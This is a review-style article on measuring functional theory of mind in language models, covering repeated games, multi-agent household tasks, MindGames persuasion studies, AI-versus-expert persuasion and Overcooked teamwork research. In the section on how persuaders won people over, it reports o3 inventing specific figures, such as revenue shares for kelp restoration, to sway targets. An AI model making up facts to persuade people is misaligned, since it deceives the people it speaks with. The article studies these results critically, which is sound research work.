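When Riemer and colleagues asked Mixtral outright what its partner would do, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%. When they asked it to reason step by step first, accuracy fell to 33.5%, about what guessing would achieve. They noticed the drop, and suggest that the question format is further from what the models learned in training and closer to what a decision requires. But the drop also weakens their most striking result. When both tasks used ordinary questions, Llama-3 had almost no gap between prediction and play in rock-paper-scissors, though with step-by-step reasoning it played far better than its predictions would have allowed. Llama-2's 96.8% may reflect its ability to continue a repetitive text more than its knowledge of a partner.

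Format doesn't explain the whole gap, though. In the Battle of the Sexes, Mistral Large 2 answered ordinary questions for both tasks and correctly predicted 93.5% of moves. Its regret was 1.955, but it would have been 0.575 if the model had acted on its predictions.

The researchers also tried to help the models use the information they had by having them write down plans and insights for the next round, reflect on their mistakes, or summarise the history before choosing. Another method was *social prompting*, in which the model first predicts its partner's move and then sees that prediction when it chooses its own. With this method, Mixtral's predictions were 92.0% correct in rock-paper-scissors, but its regret was still 0.643, compared with 0.119 for a rational player with the same information.

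How much these methods helped depended on the model. With Mistral Large 2, all four reported variants lowered regret against fixed partners in all three games, though never to the tabular learner's level. With Llama-3, every method did worse than a plain question in at least one game. Giving Llama-3 three worked examples of good reasoning cut its regret in rock-paper-scissors to 0.121, but in the prisoner's dilemma its regret with the same technique was 2.773, compared with 1.75 for random play.

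### Telling the model what its partner will do

In the most informative condition, the researchers always told Llama-3 70B its partner's actual next move, so the model did not have to predict anything. The table gives the model's regret against fixed partners, and the row for random play is calculated from the payoffs.

| Condition | Rock-paper-scissors | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's dilemma |
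|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 1.00 | 4.25 | 1.75 |
| Tabular learner | 0.083 | 0.211 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3, asked for its move | 0.444 | 1.391 | 0.996 |
| Told the partner's move | 0.238 | 1.343 | 0.839 |
| Also told to maximise its points | 0.153 | 0.785 | 0.767 |
| As above, without the history | 1.275 | 2.060 | 0.206 |
| As above, without the payoffs | 0.103 | 0.883 | 0.241 |

Even when given the partner's move, the model did worse than a learner that had to discover both the payoffs and the partner's habits. Generosity can't explain this in the Battle of the Sexes, where both players get nothing if they fail to match, though it might in the prisoner's dilemma, where a model could cooperate to be nice.

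The row without the history is the most informative one for rock-paper-scissors. The researchers labelled the moves with neutral letters, so the model couldn't rely on knowing that paper beats rock. It had the rules, the partner's next move and an instruction to maximise its points. It only needed to find the line in the rules with the highest score, but it did worse than random. With the history but no payoffs, it did nearly as well as the tabular learner, presumably because it could repeat whatever had won before.

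At least part of the failure has nothing to do with the partner, because a model that can't pick the best reply to a known move would also fail if a coin toss chose the moves. Riemer and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of reasoning over long records. The prisoner's dilemma results partly support this, since the model did much better there when given only the history or only the payoffs than when given both. But the failure without the history happened with a very short prompt, so length isn't the only problem.

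### Acting well while predicting badly

DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B, a smaller model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem at length before answering, had the opposite pattern. Against fixed partners in rock-paper-scissors, its regret was 0.074, slightly better than the tabular learner's, but it predicted only 63.7% of their moves. Riemer and colleagues found this puzzling and took it as further evidence that predicting a partner well and responding well to that partner don't imply each other.

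Against a partner that never changes, a player could win without predicting anything. It can play Paper again because Paper has won every time, which is a habit in Ho and colleagues' sense. The DeepSeek model also had an advantage over Llama-3 because its prompts used the real names of the moves.

Habits of this kind fail against the tit-for-tat partner in rock-paper-scissors, which plays whatever beats the model's last move. If the model plays Rock, the partner will play Paper next, so the model should switch to Scissors. Cycling through Rock, Scissors and Paper wins every round after the first, but no single move keeps winning. The DeepSeek model had a regret of 0.906 here and predicted 38.6% of moves, barely better than chance on both. Mixtral, Llama-3 and Mistral Large 2 had regrets between 0.90 and 1.54 with every prompting method, so none of them did much better than random play. The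 tabular learner's regret was about 0.2.

In the prisoner's dilemma with a tit-for-tat partner, even a player who predicts every next move perfectly can do poorly. Defecting earns more in any single round, whatever the partner does, but the partner copies each defection. A player who always picks the best reply to the next move therefore earns 5 points a round, compared with 8 for steady cooperation. To do better, the player needs to forecast how its own move will change the partner's behaviour, as well as what the partner will do next. Simple accuracy at predicting moves doesn't account for this, but the third measure does, because it uses moves chosen for their long-run value.

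Most of the language models had regrets of about 2.4 to 2.8 in this condition, close to the 3 points lost by always defecting. Mistral Large 2 had a regret of only 0.417 when given worked examples. The reported regret for the DeepSeek model is 4.789, which can't be right under the payoffs that Riemer and colleagues list. Against a partner that copies the previous move, no sequence of choices averages much below 5 points, and the best averages about 8, so regret can hardly exceed 3. The model may well have played badly, but this figure isn't a reliable measure of how badly.

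In the Battle of the Sexes, by contrast, the DeepSeek model played almost perfectly against the tit-for-tat partner, with a regret of 0.045. In this game, a player only has to keep choosing its favourite option and the partner will follow.

### Is low regret a sign of understanding?

The tabular learner, which is a table of numbers, performed best overall in these experiments. It does not represent beliefs or wants, and it would treat a slot machine exactly as it treats a person. If functional theory of mind means low regret, the tabular learner has more of it than any of the Llama models.

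Riemer and colleagues accept this. They use "theory of mind" to describe behaviour, and hold that a capability should be defined by the problem it solves, not by the method. They also cite a reinforcement learning result that learners without a model of their surroundings can express any behaviour that learners with one can. Their definition is reasonable for people who build agents, but it means we can't tell from low regret alone whether an agent understands its partner or has only learned which actions earn reward. The difference shows when the partner changes in a way the agent hasn't met, which a partner that plays Rock for 100 rounds never does.

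Riemer and colleagues propose a way to check whether a game requires adapting to a partner. They measure the regret from using the best strategy against one partner on another partner drawn at random. In rock-paper-scissors with fixed partners, this regret is 1.0 per round, so a strategy that suits one partner is on average no better than random play against the next. In the prisoner's dilemma with fixed partners, the regret is zero because defecting is the best reply to both partners. The results from that condition therefore measure how readily a model defects and provide little evidence about whether it told its partners apart.

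Calculating regret also requires the tester to know the best possible response, which is easy when the partner is a one-line program but generally impossible when the partner is a person. Riemer and colleagues answer that testers can use total reward instead, because it differs from regret only by a constant when the partner stays the same. Total reward is enough to rank agents that face the same partner, but it doesn't show how much better any of them could have done. The ranking also may not hold for agents tested with different people, since no two people are quite the same partner.

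The random player's equilibrium strategy limits how much it can lose to an unknown opponent who may be looking for a weakness. Riemer and colleagues think this is the right aim when every player is a capable AI, but people don't play equilibria, and an agent that ignores how a particular person behaves gives up most of the benefit of working with them. They add that people won't want an agent to exploit them when their interests conflict, which they see as another reason to measure how well it could do so.

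The results don't fit the defence very well anyway. In a prisoner's dilemma of known length, the equilibrium is to defect every time, which is also the best reply to a fixed partner. A model playing the equilibrium would have had no regret, but Llama-3's regret was 0.996 with ordinary questions. Caution also seems an unlikely reason to play randomly against someone who has chosen Rock fifty times in a row.

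Other objections are practical. Riemer and colleagues grant that prediction may be all that matters for a tool that only gives people insights to act on, though they think most such tools would be more useful if they also recommended an action. They also grant that further training would easily fix the models' play in these games, but answer that companies don't retrain a model for each user, so it has to adapt from the conversation alone. They stand by their claim that existing theory-of-mind tests are "broken", because a high score could lead someone to let an agent act before it is ready. But the tests they criticise do measure prediction, so "incomplete" would be fairer.

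### Do newer models still have the gap?

Newer models have largely overcome the difficulty in rock-paper-scissors. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open GPT OSS 120B in 300-round games against 15 programs. Some of the programs were much harder to predict than a partner that always plays Rock. One rule they used was to play, nine times out of ten, the move that would have beaten the opponent's previous move. This is a slightly noisy version of the tit-for-tat partner that defeated all the earlier language models. An earlier study had recorded 411 people playing against the same programs.

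The frontier models won more often than the people did, and against more complicated opponents. They received much the same instructions as the people and had no special software. To find out how they won, Wang and colleagues used an automated system to search for short programs that predict each player's moves. The best program for Gemini 2.5 Pro keeps a more elaborate record of its opponent than the best program for people. The researchers caution that a program that predicts moves well may not describe what produces them. They also didn't ask the models to predict their opponents' moves as a separate task, so the study shows that the models responded well but doesn't measure the gap between predicting and responding. Google employed the whole team and makes two of the four models.

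In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) made a comparison closer to Riemer's and found that the gap persists in open models. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played repeated two-move games against opponents that chose each move with a fixed probability. The team asked the models about their opponents and also trained *linear probes*, simple statistical tools that read information from a model's internal activations, to recover the opponent's strategy. The probes were usually more accurate than the models' own answers. The models would have done better in about 95% of games if they had played the best response to the strategy the probes recovered.

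Part of the trouble was that the models preferred certain letters as answers. Adding the recovered beliefs to the prompt didn't reliably improve play, much as Llama-3 had failed to make good use of the information about its partner's move. In the main version of the game, the models also had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, which probably made them perform worse than they would in normal use.

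"Belief" may be too strong a word for what the probes found. The team trained them on the correct answers, so a probe can find information in the model whether or not the model uses it. Sobotka and colleagues checked whether a similar tool could do as well from the raw record of moves. It came close only for the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past moves. The opponent's strategy matters most in this comparison, and the probe for it may have found little beyond that count.

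### Working out what to tell a partner

The matrix games leave out most of what went wrong between Maria and her assistant, because the players can't talk. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 300 tasks in which two or more language-model agents share a simulated house. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, can send only a few messages and knows things that the others don't. One might know which cabinet a picture frame belongs on but be unable to enter the kitchen where the cabinet stands. The team succeeds if every object ends up in the right state.

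At the end, the researchers also ask each agent about the others' knowledge, for example what a partner would report about whether a cabinet is open. This gives both a literal score and a functional score for the same task. To rule out failures of navigation or handling, they first give every agent all the private information and drop any task the agents still can't do.

Juneja and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, o3 and Gemini Pro, and ran each task three times. On the hard half of the tasks, no model completed any task in all three runs, though the models answered 45.0% of the questions about their partners correctly. These two results aren't comparable, because the first requires success in all three runs and the second is an average over single runs. Averaged over single runs, the models completed about 5% of the tasks. If both scores require success in all three runs,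 they are 0% for the tasks and about 16% for the questions. The models did better on the questions by either measure, but the gap is smaller than the 45 points between the original figures.

On the standard half, there was no gap on average: the models completed about 19% of the tasks and answered about 19% of the questions correctly. Gemini Flash completed 42.5% of the tasks but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly. The difference between the halves comes from how the researchers made them. A language model wrote the tasks from examples, and 90% of the examples for the hard half were tasks that leading models had already failed, compared with 80% for the standard half. According to an appendix, the researchers normally kept a new task only if the model used for checking failed it with private information. Some gap was bound to appear, because this process selects for tasks that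 models fail but not for questions that they answer incorrectly.

The individual failures are better evidence. The researchers read 40 of them and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one, the agent who knew where the picture frame belonged spent fifteen turns on its own chores without telling anyone, like Maria's assistant. Its partner guessed, and sent a third agent to put the frame on the wrong cabinet. By the time the first agent spoke up, it was too late to move the frame.

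These agents may still have understood their partners but been bad at setting priorities. When Juneja and colleagues let the private instructions include advice on whom to tell and what to ask, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. The agents could carry out more plans than they could devise, so much of the difficulty lay in working out what a partner needed to hear.

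## Persuasion and planning: changing what a partner believes

Persuasion is a harder version of working out what a partner needs to hear. The persuader has to decide what the partner should believe, then find something to say or do that will produce that belief.

Ho and colleagues call this ability *planning theory of mind*. It means using a causal theory of mind during an interaction to plan how to change what someone believes or does, as Grace would by getting Harold to look out of the south window.

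A planned change that works is better evidence of understanding than a correct forecast. Grace could forecast what Harold will do from his habits alone, but those habits wouldn't give her the idea of sending him to the window. A forecast is also easier to get right by luck. Sally can look for her marble in only two places, so a guesser is right half the time, but Grace could make thousands of different remarks, and most of them wouldn't change where Harold goes. A planner also has to notice what she doesn't know about the other person and find out, which the reader of a test story doesn't have to do.

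Success is still weak evidence of understanding if almost anything would have worked. Some arguments persuade nearly everyone, and a persuader who has learned one can succeed without understanding the listener. A good test therefore needs a target whom stock arguments don't persuade, and whose beliefs and desires change from one game to the next.

### A game in which saying everything loses

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game of this kind called MindGames. A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, such as policies on ocean energy, over eight turns. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't change each of three attributes, such as energy production, marine life and the coastal economy, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and has to get the target to choose a particular proposal. The target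 knows only five, and it likes, dislikes or doesn't care about each attribute.

The researchers used a program to search for games in which the target initially prefers a rival proposal, would switch to the persuader's proposal if it learned two of its four missing facts, but would choose the third proposal if it learned all four.

In an invented game with this property, a town is deciding what to do with its old market hall. Priya wants plan A, but Tom makes the decision. He likes visitors and green space and dislikes noise.

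| | Visitors | Noise | Green space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | more (Tom doesn't know) | more | more |
| Plan B | no change | less (Tom doesn't know) | more (Tom doesn't know) |
| Plan C | more | more (Tom doesn't know) | no change |

A plan gains a point for each effect Tom likes and loses one for each he dislikes. Anything he doesn't know counts as zero.

| What Tom knows | A | B | C | Tom's choice |
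|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five facts he starts with | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that A brings visitors | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (tie) |
| Also that C brings noise | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All nine facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

Priya wins by telling Tom that A would bring visitors and that C would bring noise. Either fact alone leaves a tie, which the target in MindGames settles in favour of whatever it preferred earlier. If she also describes everything good about B, Tom chooses B. The right facts also depend on what Tom likes. If he liked noise, hearing about it would make him keener on C.

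To find out how often somebody would win by chance, suppose a persuader states n of the nine facts at random, perhaps repeating some. Two of the facts help, two spoil the game and Tom already knows the other five. The chance of winning is:

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of never mentioning either spoiling fact. The bracket is the chance of mentioning both helpful facts if every fact stated is one of the other seven. It subtracts the chance of missing each helpful fact, then adds back the chance of missing both, which was subtracted twice. The result peaks at 7.5% when n is six, because a persuader who states fewer facts will probably miss a helpful one, and one who states more will probably reveal a spoiling one. Moore and colleagues rounded this peak up to 10% for their earlier experiments and used 7.5% for the later ones.

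But a persuader can beat that baseline without thinking about Tom. In the market hall game, the persuader can win by describing A and C in full and never mentioning B, because the two helpful facts are the only ones about A and C that Tom doesn't know. A persuader who described A and one rival picked at random would win half of such games. The example that Moore and colleagues work through has the same layout, and they accept in their later paper that the random baseline doesn't exclude simple rules. A success rate above 10% is therefore weak evidence of planning unless the persuader's questions and choices of fact also suggest planning.

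### With and without a view of the target's mind

In the game's *shown* condition, which the papers call "revealed", the persuader can see the target's likes and dislikes and the five facts the target knows, so one well-chosen message can win. In the *hidden* condition, the persuader sees none of this. It has to realise that the target may know and want different things, ask about them, and judge when it has learned enough before deciding what to disclose.

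In the 2025 experiment, the target was a scripted partner called a "naively rational" bot. It always picked the proposal that best fit its values and its information. It answered questions truthfully, accepted whatever it was told as true and volunteered no information, and eloquence had no effect on it. GPT-4o detected the facts and questions in each incoming message, and the bot sent a canned reply.

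Moore and colleagues had 124 people play 401 games and compared their results with those of OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024. People won 29% of the hidden games, well above the 10% baseline, and 22% of the shown games. o1-preview won 78% of the shown games but didn't reliably beat the baseline in the hidden ones. The reported differences imply two conflicting win rates for o1-preview in the hidden games: about 18%, based on its 11-point deficit to people, and 10%, based on its 68-point gain in the shown games. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, had a similar pattern, while GPT-4o and two Llama models won at most 20% of even the shown games.

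The conversations help explain why. People asked about everything they needed to know in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%. In the hidden condition, o1-preview stated an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. The bot retains every fact it is told, so a persuader can't take back facts that spoil the persuasion. People's success rate rose from zero after one message to 20% after three and 29% after eight. The models did about as well with one message as with eight.

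The researchers then changed the instructions for the hidden condition. A hint about asking for the target's preferences didn't improve results, but a worked example of a successful game raised o1-preview's success rate from about 20% to 60%. When it had to pick each move from a menu of questions and disclosures, it won 80% of games, about as many as in the shown condition. Each version had only 20 games, so these rates are rough, but the rise from about 20% to 80% is too large to be chance. Once prompted to ask, o1-preview could use the answers. The weaker models also asked more in these versions, sometimes in every game, but won no more often.

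Moore and colleagues hold that asking the right questions is essential to theory of mind, because a persuader who asks must represent the other person as having beliefs and wants that the persuader doesn't yet know. This seems right for a working assistant, which won't have a menu to prompt it to find out what Maria knows. Still, o1-preview showed some ability to reason about minds. It could work out what to tell a target whose beliefs and wants it knew, but it usually didn't ask about them when they were unknown.

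### The same game with human targets

In 2026 Moore and colleagues repeated the game with o3, a stronger OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, in three experiments that gave the target progressively more freedom. In the first, the target was the same bot as before, and the researchers compared o3 with the people from the 2025 experiment. In the second, which had 152 participants, people played the target. The researchers assigned them values and paid them a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fitted those values. In the third, which had 79 participants, the targets acted on their own views, which the researchers estimated from a survey, so a persuader could also succeed by changing what the target cared about. The researchers did not tell participants beforehand whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

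The table gives the share of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | Condition | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | shown | 22% (199 games) | 65% (about 200) |
| Bot | hidden | 29% (202) | 6% (about 200) |
| People with assigned values | shown | 35% (62) | 66% (35) |
| People with assigned values | hidden | 34% (44) | 51% (43) |
| People with their own views | shown | 54% (48) | 94% (18) |
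| People with their own views | hidden | 37% (57) | 43% (23) |

With the bot, o3 was excellent in the shown condition and no better than random in the hidden one. With human targets, it did better than human persuaders in all four comparisons, but its lead was statistically significant only in the two shown conditions. After correction for the number of comparisons, its lead in the shown condition of the third experiment narrowly missed significance.

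These samples are small. The researchers planned 200 games per condition in the second experiment but cut this to 100 when too many people dropped out. They also excluded every game in which the target's opening choice didn't fit its values, which removed half of the completed games in the second experiment and 61% in the third. The third experiment's exclusions removed 72% of o3's hidden games and 78% of its shown games, so the 94% in the table is 17 of 18 games. The opening choice came before any message, so o3 can't have caused the exclusions. When the researchers put the excluded games back, o3's lead in the third experiment was significant in the hidden condition too.

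The 7.5% baseline is also too low for human targets, because it assumes the bot's strict rules. A target choosing at random among three proposals would pick the persuader's a third of the time, which is roughly how often human persuaders succeeded in three of the four conditions with human targets. The targets weren't choosing at random, since 61% of their choices in the second experiment matched what the bot would have chosen, but beating 7.5% with them is still weaker evidence of persuasive skill than beating it with the bot.

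### How the persuaders won people over

The most informative analysis in the 2026 paper takes each conversation with a human target and works out what the bot would have chosen if it had learned the same facts. In the hidden condition of the second experiment, human persuaders won over real people in 34% of games but would have won over the bot in 2%. The o3 model won over real people in 51% of games and would also have won over the bot in 2%. In the shown condition, human persuaders would never have won over the bot, and o3 would have done so in 17% of games. So most of the persuasion, by both people and o3, didn't depend on the carefully selected disclosures that the game was meant to measure.

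Part of the gap comes from differences between the bot and human targets. The bot keeps its earlier choice in a tie, but people may give way when the persuader clearly wants something and agreeing leaves them no worse off. In some games, one proposal was better for both sides than the target's first choice, as can also happen in bargaining. In 19% of games in the second experiment, the human target ended up with a better proposal than the bot would have chosen. People also volunteered what they knew and wanted. In the hidden condition, o3 asked people only 0.4 questions per game, compared with 4.7 for the bot.

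The rest looks more like ordinary salesmanship. In one successful conversation from the third experiment, the target asked how a proposal for ocean energy would strengthen marine ecosystems. o3 replied that 2% of the project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral. The game provides only the direction of each effect, so o3 had invented these details. In another conversation, o3 similarly told the bot that a change in safety was a "10-unit swing", and the bot gave its standard reply about being perfectly rational.

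Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 succeeded with people partly by flooding them with information. It stated more facts than human persuaders in every experiment, but an analysis in their supplement gives this explanation little support. In the second experiment, the number of distinct facts a persuader disclosed didn't predict success, and longer messages were associated with less success after controlling for who the persuader was. The analysis covers few games, though, and o3's messages were so much longer than people's that the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of the persuader.

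### Does o3 lack a planning theory of mind?

Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion and planning theory of mind are separate abilities. They think that people have a causal model of the target, which they use when they have to, and that o3 relies on associations. The evidence for these two claims isn't equally good.

The replay is good evidence that persuading people doesn't require planning theory of mind. Human persuaders who could plan disclosures in the first experiment hardly did so when the target was a person, but they still persuaded about a third of their targets. An agent's success at changing people's minds is therefore poor evidence that it understands them, whatever turns out to be true of o3.

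The other claim, that o3 has no planning theory of mind, rests mainly on its 6% success rate with the bot in the hidden condition. o3 asked 4.7 questions per game, compared with 6.1 for people, so the natural explanation in 2025, that the model didn't ask questions, fits it less well. It also disclosed 5.3 facts, compared with 2.5 for people, and disclosures can't be undone. In one lost game, o3 opened by praising a proposal for speeding up AI development and raising public trust. It didn't ask how the target felt about those two things until three messages later, and the bot replied that it disliked both. In another hidden game, a person began by asking what the target was choosing and what it liked, then compared just two proposals, and won.

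Telling first and asking later could come from lacking a model of the target. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that it could also come from poor planning over several steps or from losing track of what the target knows. It may also be a habit from training, which mostly rewards chatbots for giving people information. The 2025 menu experiment shows how much prompting can matter, but the comparison between people and models is fair in one respect, because both received much the same instructions.

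The bot may also put language models at a particular disadvantage because it never volunteers information. In ordinary conversation people offer relevant information without being asked, and models learn from vast amounts of such conversation. People did better with the same bot, so it can be persuaded. But the bot didn't always register what it was told. A human rater checked 74 messages from across the experiments and found that GPT-4o had missed the disclosure in 8 of the 34 that contained one. A missed disclosure would leave the bot's beliefs unchanged, however well the persuader had planned.

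The results for the shown condition are also hard to explain if o3 was purely associative. To win, it had to choose facts that would change the target's preference and hold back others that would spoil the result, and it did so in 65% of games. Moore and colleagues answer that it could have done this by matching, which means mentioning what the target likes about o3's proposal and dislikes about the target's own favourite. That rule would work, but using a causal model would lead to the same plan, so the shown condition can't establish which of the two o3 used.

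Human participants did no better when they could see the target's mental state, although this information should help anyone who can plan what to disclose. Moore and colleagues think many participants struggled to follow the instructions or to keep track of up to seventeen pieces of information. Individual scores varied widely, with some people winning every game and others none, so the human average of 29% combines people who clearly could do the task with people who may never have understood it.

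The o3 model dates from April 2025, and neither paper tests a later one. The evidence suggests that o3, on its own, didn't gather what it needed from an unhelpful partner before it acted. That is a serious weakness in an assistant, but it doesn't establish that o3 relies only on association.

### Expert persuaders and the volume of claims

The human persuaders in MindGames were online workers with no special talent for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against much stronger persuaders, including 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), professional canvassers and the winners of a persuasion tournament among 1,154 ordinary people. The debaters helped to choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and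 Gemini 2.5 Pro, were instructed to persuade by providing information.

Each person being persuaded rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about a non-political topic, AI moved people about 13 points towards the position it argued for. Elite debaters moved them 8.3 points, canvassers 6.9 and randomly chosen people 4.7. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. After this coaching, the debaters were still about 4 points behind the AI.

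The gap between the AI and the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held the AI to the debaters' reply length and speed. Without that limit, the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for less, 75%.

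These figures don't prove that the claims persuaded people. The limit changed length and speed as well as the number of claims, and a correlation across 13 group averages can look stronger than the relationship within a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also leave open why claims might work. Each might add a little, or a long list might look like a strong case. A third explanation, which matters more for judging an agent's understanding, is that a persuader who makes 37 claims is more likely to hit on the one that moves the listener. If so, a persuader who could have used one remark if it knew what Tom cared about could make up for not knowing by making many.

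In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the partner's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These attempts to work from the listener's point of view were no more persuasive than the fact-based conversations. The persuaders were describing their own approach, so their reports don't show how well they understood their partners.

The advantage extended to donations in a separate experiment, where people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for that charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

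Most of the change in attitudes faded too. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human debaters' and canvassers' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. This bears on Moore and colleagues' prediction that people will outdo models like o3 at persuading listeners who weigh arguments carefully. Psychologists generally find that opinions formed without much thought fade faster. If the AI had only overwhelmed people before they could think, its effect should have faded faster than the humans' effect, but it didn't. Nobody has yet directly compared careful and careless listeners.

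### Changing beliefs without talking

All these results are hard to interpret because persuasive language can work for reasons unrelated to the listener's particular beliefs. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) removes persuasive language from the task. Its agents have to give characters in a simulated building certain beliefs, and can do so only by moving people and objects. In effect, the agent has to set up the situation in the Sally story instead of answering a question about it.

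In one example, the goal is for Olivia to end up in the cafeteria, believing the laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The agent first brings Olivia and the laptop into the break room, so that she sees it there. It then sends her to the cafeteria before moving the laptop to reception, because otherwise she would see it being moved. Harder goals combine up to three such requirements or involve one character's beliefs about another's beliefs, such as making Liam believe something false about what Ava believes.

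The researchers created 120 goals and set each in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception, for a total of 600 tasks. They tested six models and 40 people. The people used a drag-and-drop display because participants in a text-only pilot had done surprisingly badly. After passing two practice tasks, each person did 15 tasks, so the group covered every task once. GPT-5, from August 2025, passed about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to beat the human group.

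A false belief is harder to produce than a true one, because the agent has to control what the character doesn't see. People passed 55% of the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. Slater and colleagues also made a question-and-answer version of every task. They generated a story in which the goal is achieved, then asked the model where each person and object was and what each character believed. The model passed only if it answered every question correctly. The table gives the results for the false-belief tasks, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

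| Model | Passed by answering | Passed by acting | Answering only | Acting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 62 tasks | 74 tasks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 172 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 222 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 238 | 16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0% | 44 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% | 32 | 0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score for answering questions but failed about two thirds of the tasks when it had to act. A tester who saw only its answers would badly overestimate it. The larger Claude models also did worse at acting than at answering. Acting is harder partly because every requirement has to hold at the same time, whereas a model can take questions one by one. GPT-5 did slightly better at acting, but the difference could easily be chance. Adding more complicated goals, with four or five requirements, lowered both of its scores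 to between 72% and 74%, still with no real gap between them.

Slater and colleagues don't know why GPT-5 differs. They suggest that training models to work as agents may have made them better at tasks in that form. No person did the question-and-answer version, so we can't tell whether people have a gap too.

They also report that people's results varied less between settings than the models' did, and take this as a possible sign that people have a more general ability. The variation is too small to be strong evidence for this. With 88 false-belief tasks in each setting, chance alone could change GPT-5's pass rate by about four points, which is roughly the change observed.

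This task resembles the shown condition of MindGames more than the hidden one, because the agent knows exactly which beliefs to produce. The characters go wherever it sends them, have no goals of their own and believe whatever they last saw. A simple search program could solve the tasks by keeping a list of who had seen what, without representing anything else about the characters' minds. GPT-5's score is good evidence that it can plan a sequence of actions around what others will and won't see. It doesn't show whether GPT-5 would notice that Olivia already had a reason to look in reception, or would ask her if she did.

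Even for GPT-5, answering questions about a story correctly was a poor predictor of staging that story successfully. It failed to stage the story in 18% of the cases where it answered every question correctly, and succeeded in 74 of the 102 cases where it got at least one answer wrong.

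## Collaborative tasks: team scores, mutual reliance and feeling understood

A team score measures how well an agent and a person do together on a shared goal, but a good score can have causes other than the agent understanding the person. Suppose Maria and her assistant finish the budget on time. The assistant may have worked out what she needed. But Maria may also have noticed that it kept overlooking things and worked around it, or the job may have been easy enough for either of them to do alone.

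Besides the team's score, researchers measure *reliance*, meaning how much each side's actions depend on what the other side has done. They also ask people whether they feel understood. An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and none of them directly tests whether the agent correctly understands what its partner knows and wants.

### Overcooked and Hanabi

Much of this research uses versions of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In a common version, the players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both players get the points for each soup, regardless of who did the work.

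In 2019 Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained with copies of themselves did badly when a person took over as the other cook. An agent trained this way only trains with a partner that has the same habits, and the two may score very highly together only because those habits match. If both copies have learned to walk clockwise around the kitchen, for example, neither needs to watch where the other is going. A person who walks the other way will get stuck in the aisle with an agent that has never had to step aside.

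Siu and colleagues (2021) found that team scores didn't show which AI partner people preferred in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other only a few hints. Two agents with similar scores can therefore be very different to work with. However, preference doesn't measure understanding, since people may like a partner just because it is predictable.

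### Counting who relies on whom

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom*, developed a way to measure reliance from a record of the game. They describe every action by its preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before a player can do it, and its effects, which are the facts it makes true. Two actions by different players are *interdependent* if the first provides something the second needs:

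effects of the giver's action at time t ⊆ preconditions of the receiver's action at time t + k

For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter, which makes the condition "onion on counter" true. The other cook can pick up the onion only if that condition is true.

This would also count two cooks who keep passing the same onion back and forth. Biswas and colleagues therefore call an interdependence *constructive* only if the object ends up where the goal requires, such as in a soup, the giver doesn't later get it back in the same state, and the receiver hasn't already had it in that state.

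They used two kitchens. In one, each player can reach only part of the equipment, so neither can make soup alone. In the other, each player can do everything, but passing onions across a central counter is more efficient than carrying them around it. They recruited 36 students, five of whom took part in a pilot, and paired them with four agents called COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP. These agents had learned by trial and error with a varied population of artificial partners, to prepare them for unfamiliar ones. The table gives the averages with human partners.

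| Agent | Points, cooperation optional | Constructive hand-overs | Points, cooperation required | Constructive hand-overs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 56.9 | 11.4 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 44.1 | 8.7 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 60.6 | 12.1 |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 35.3 | 7.1 |

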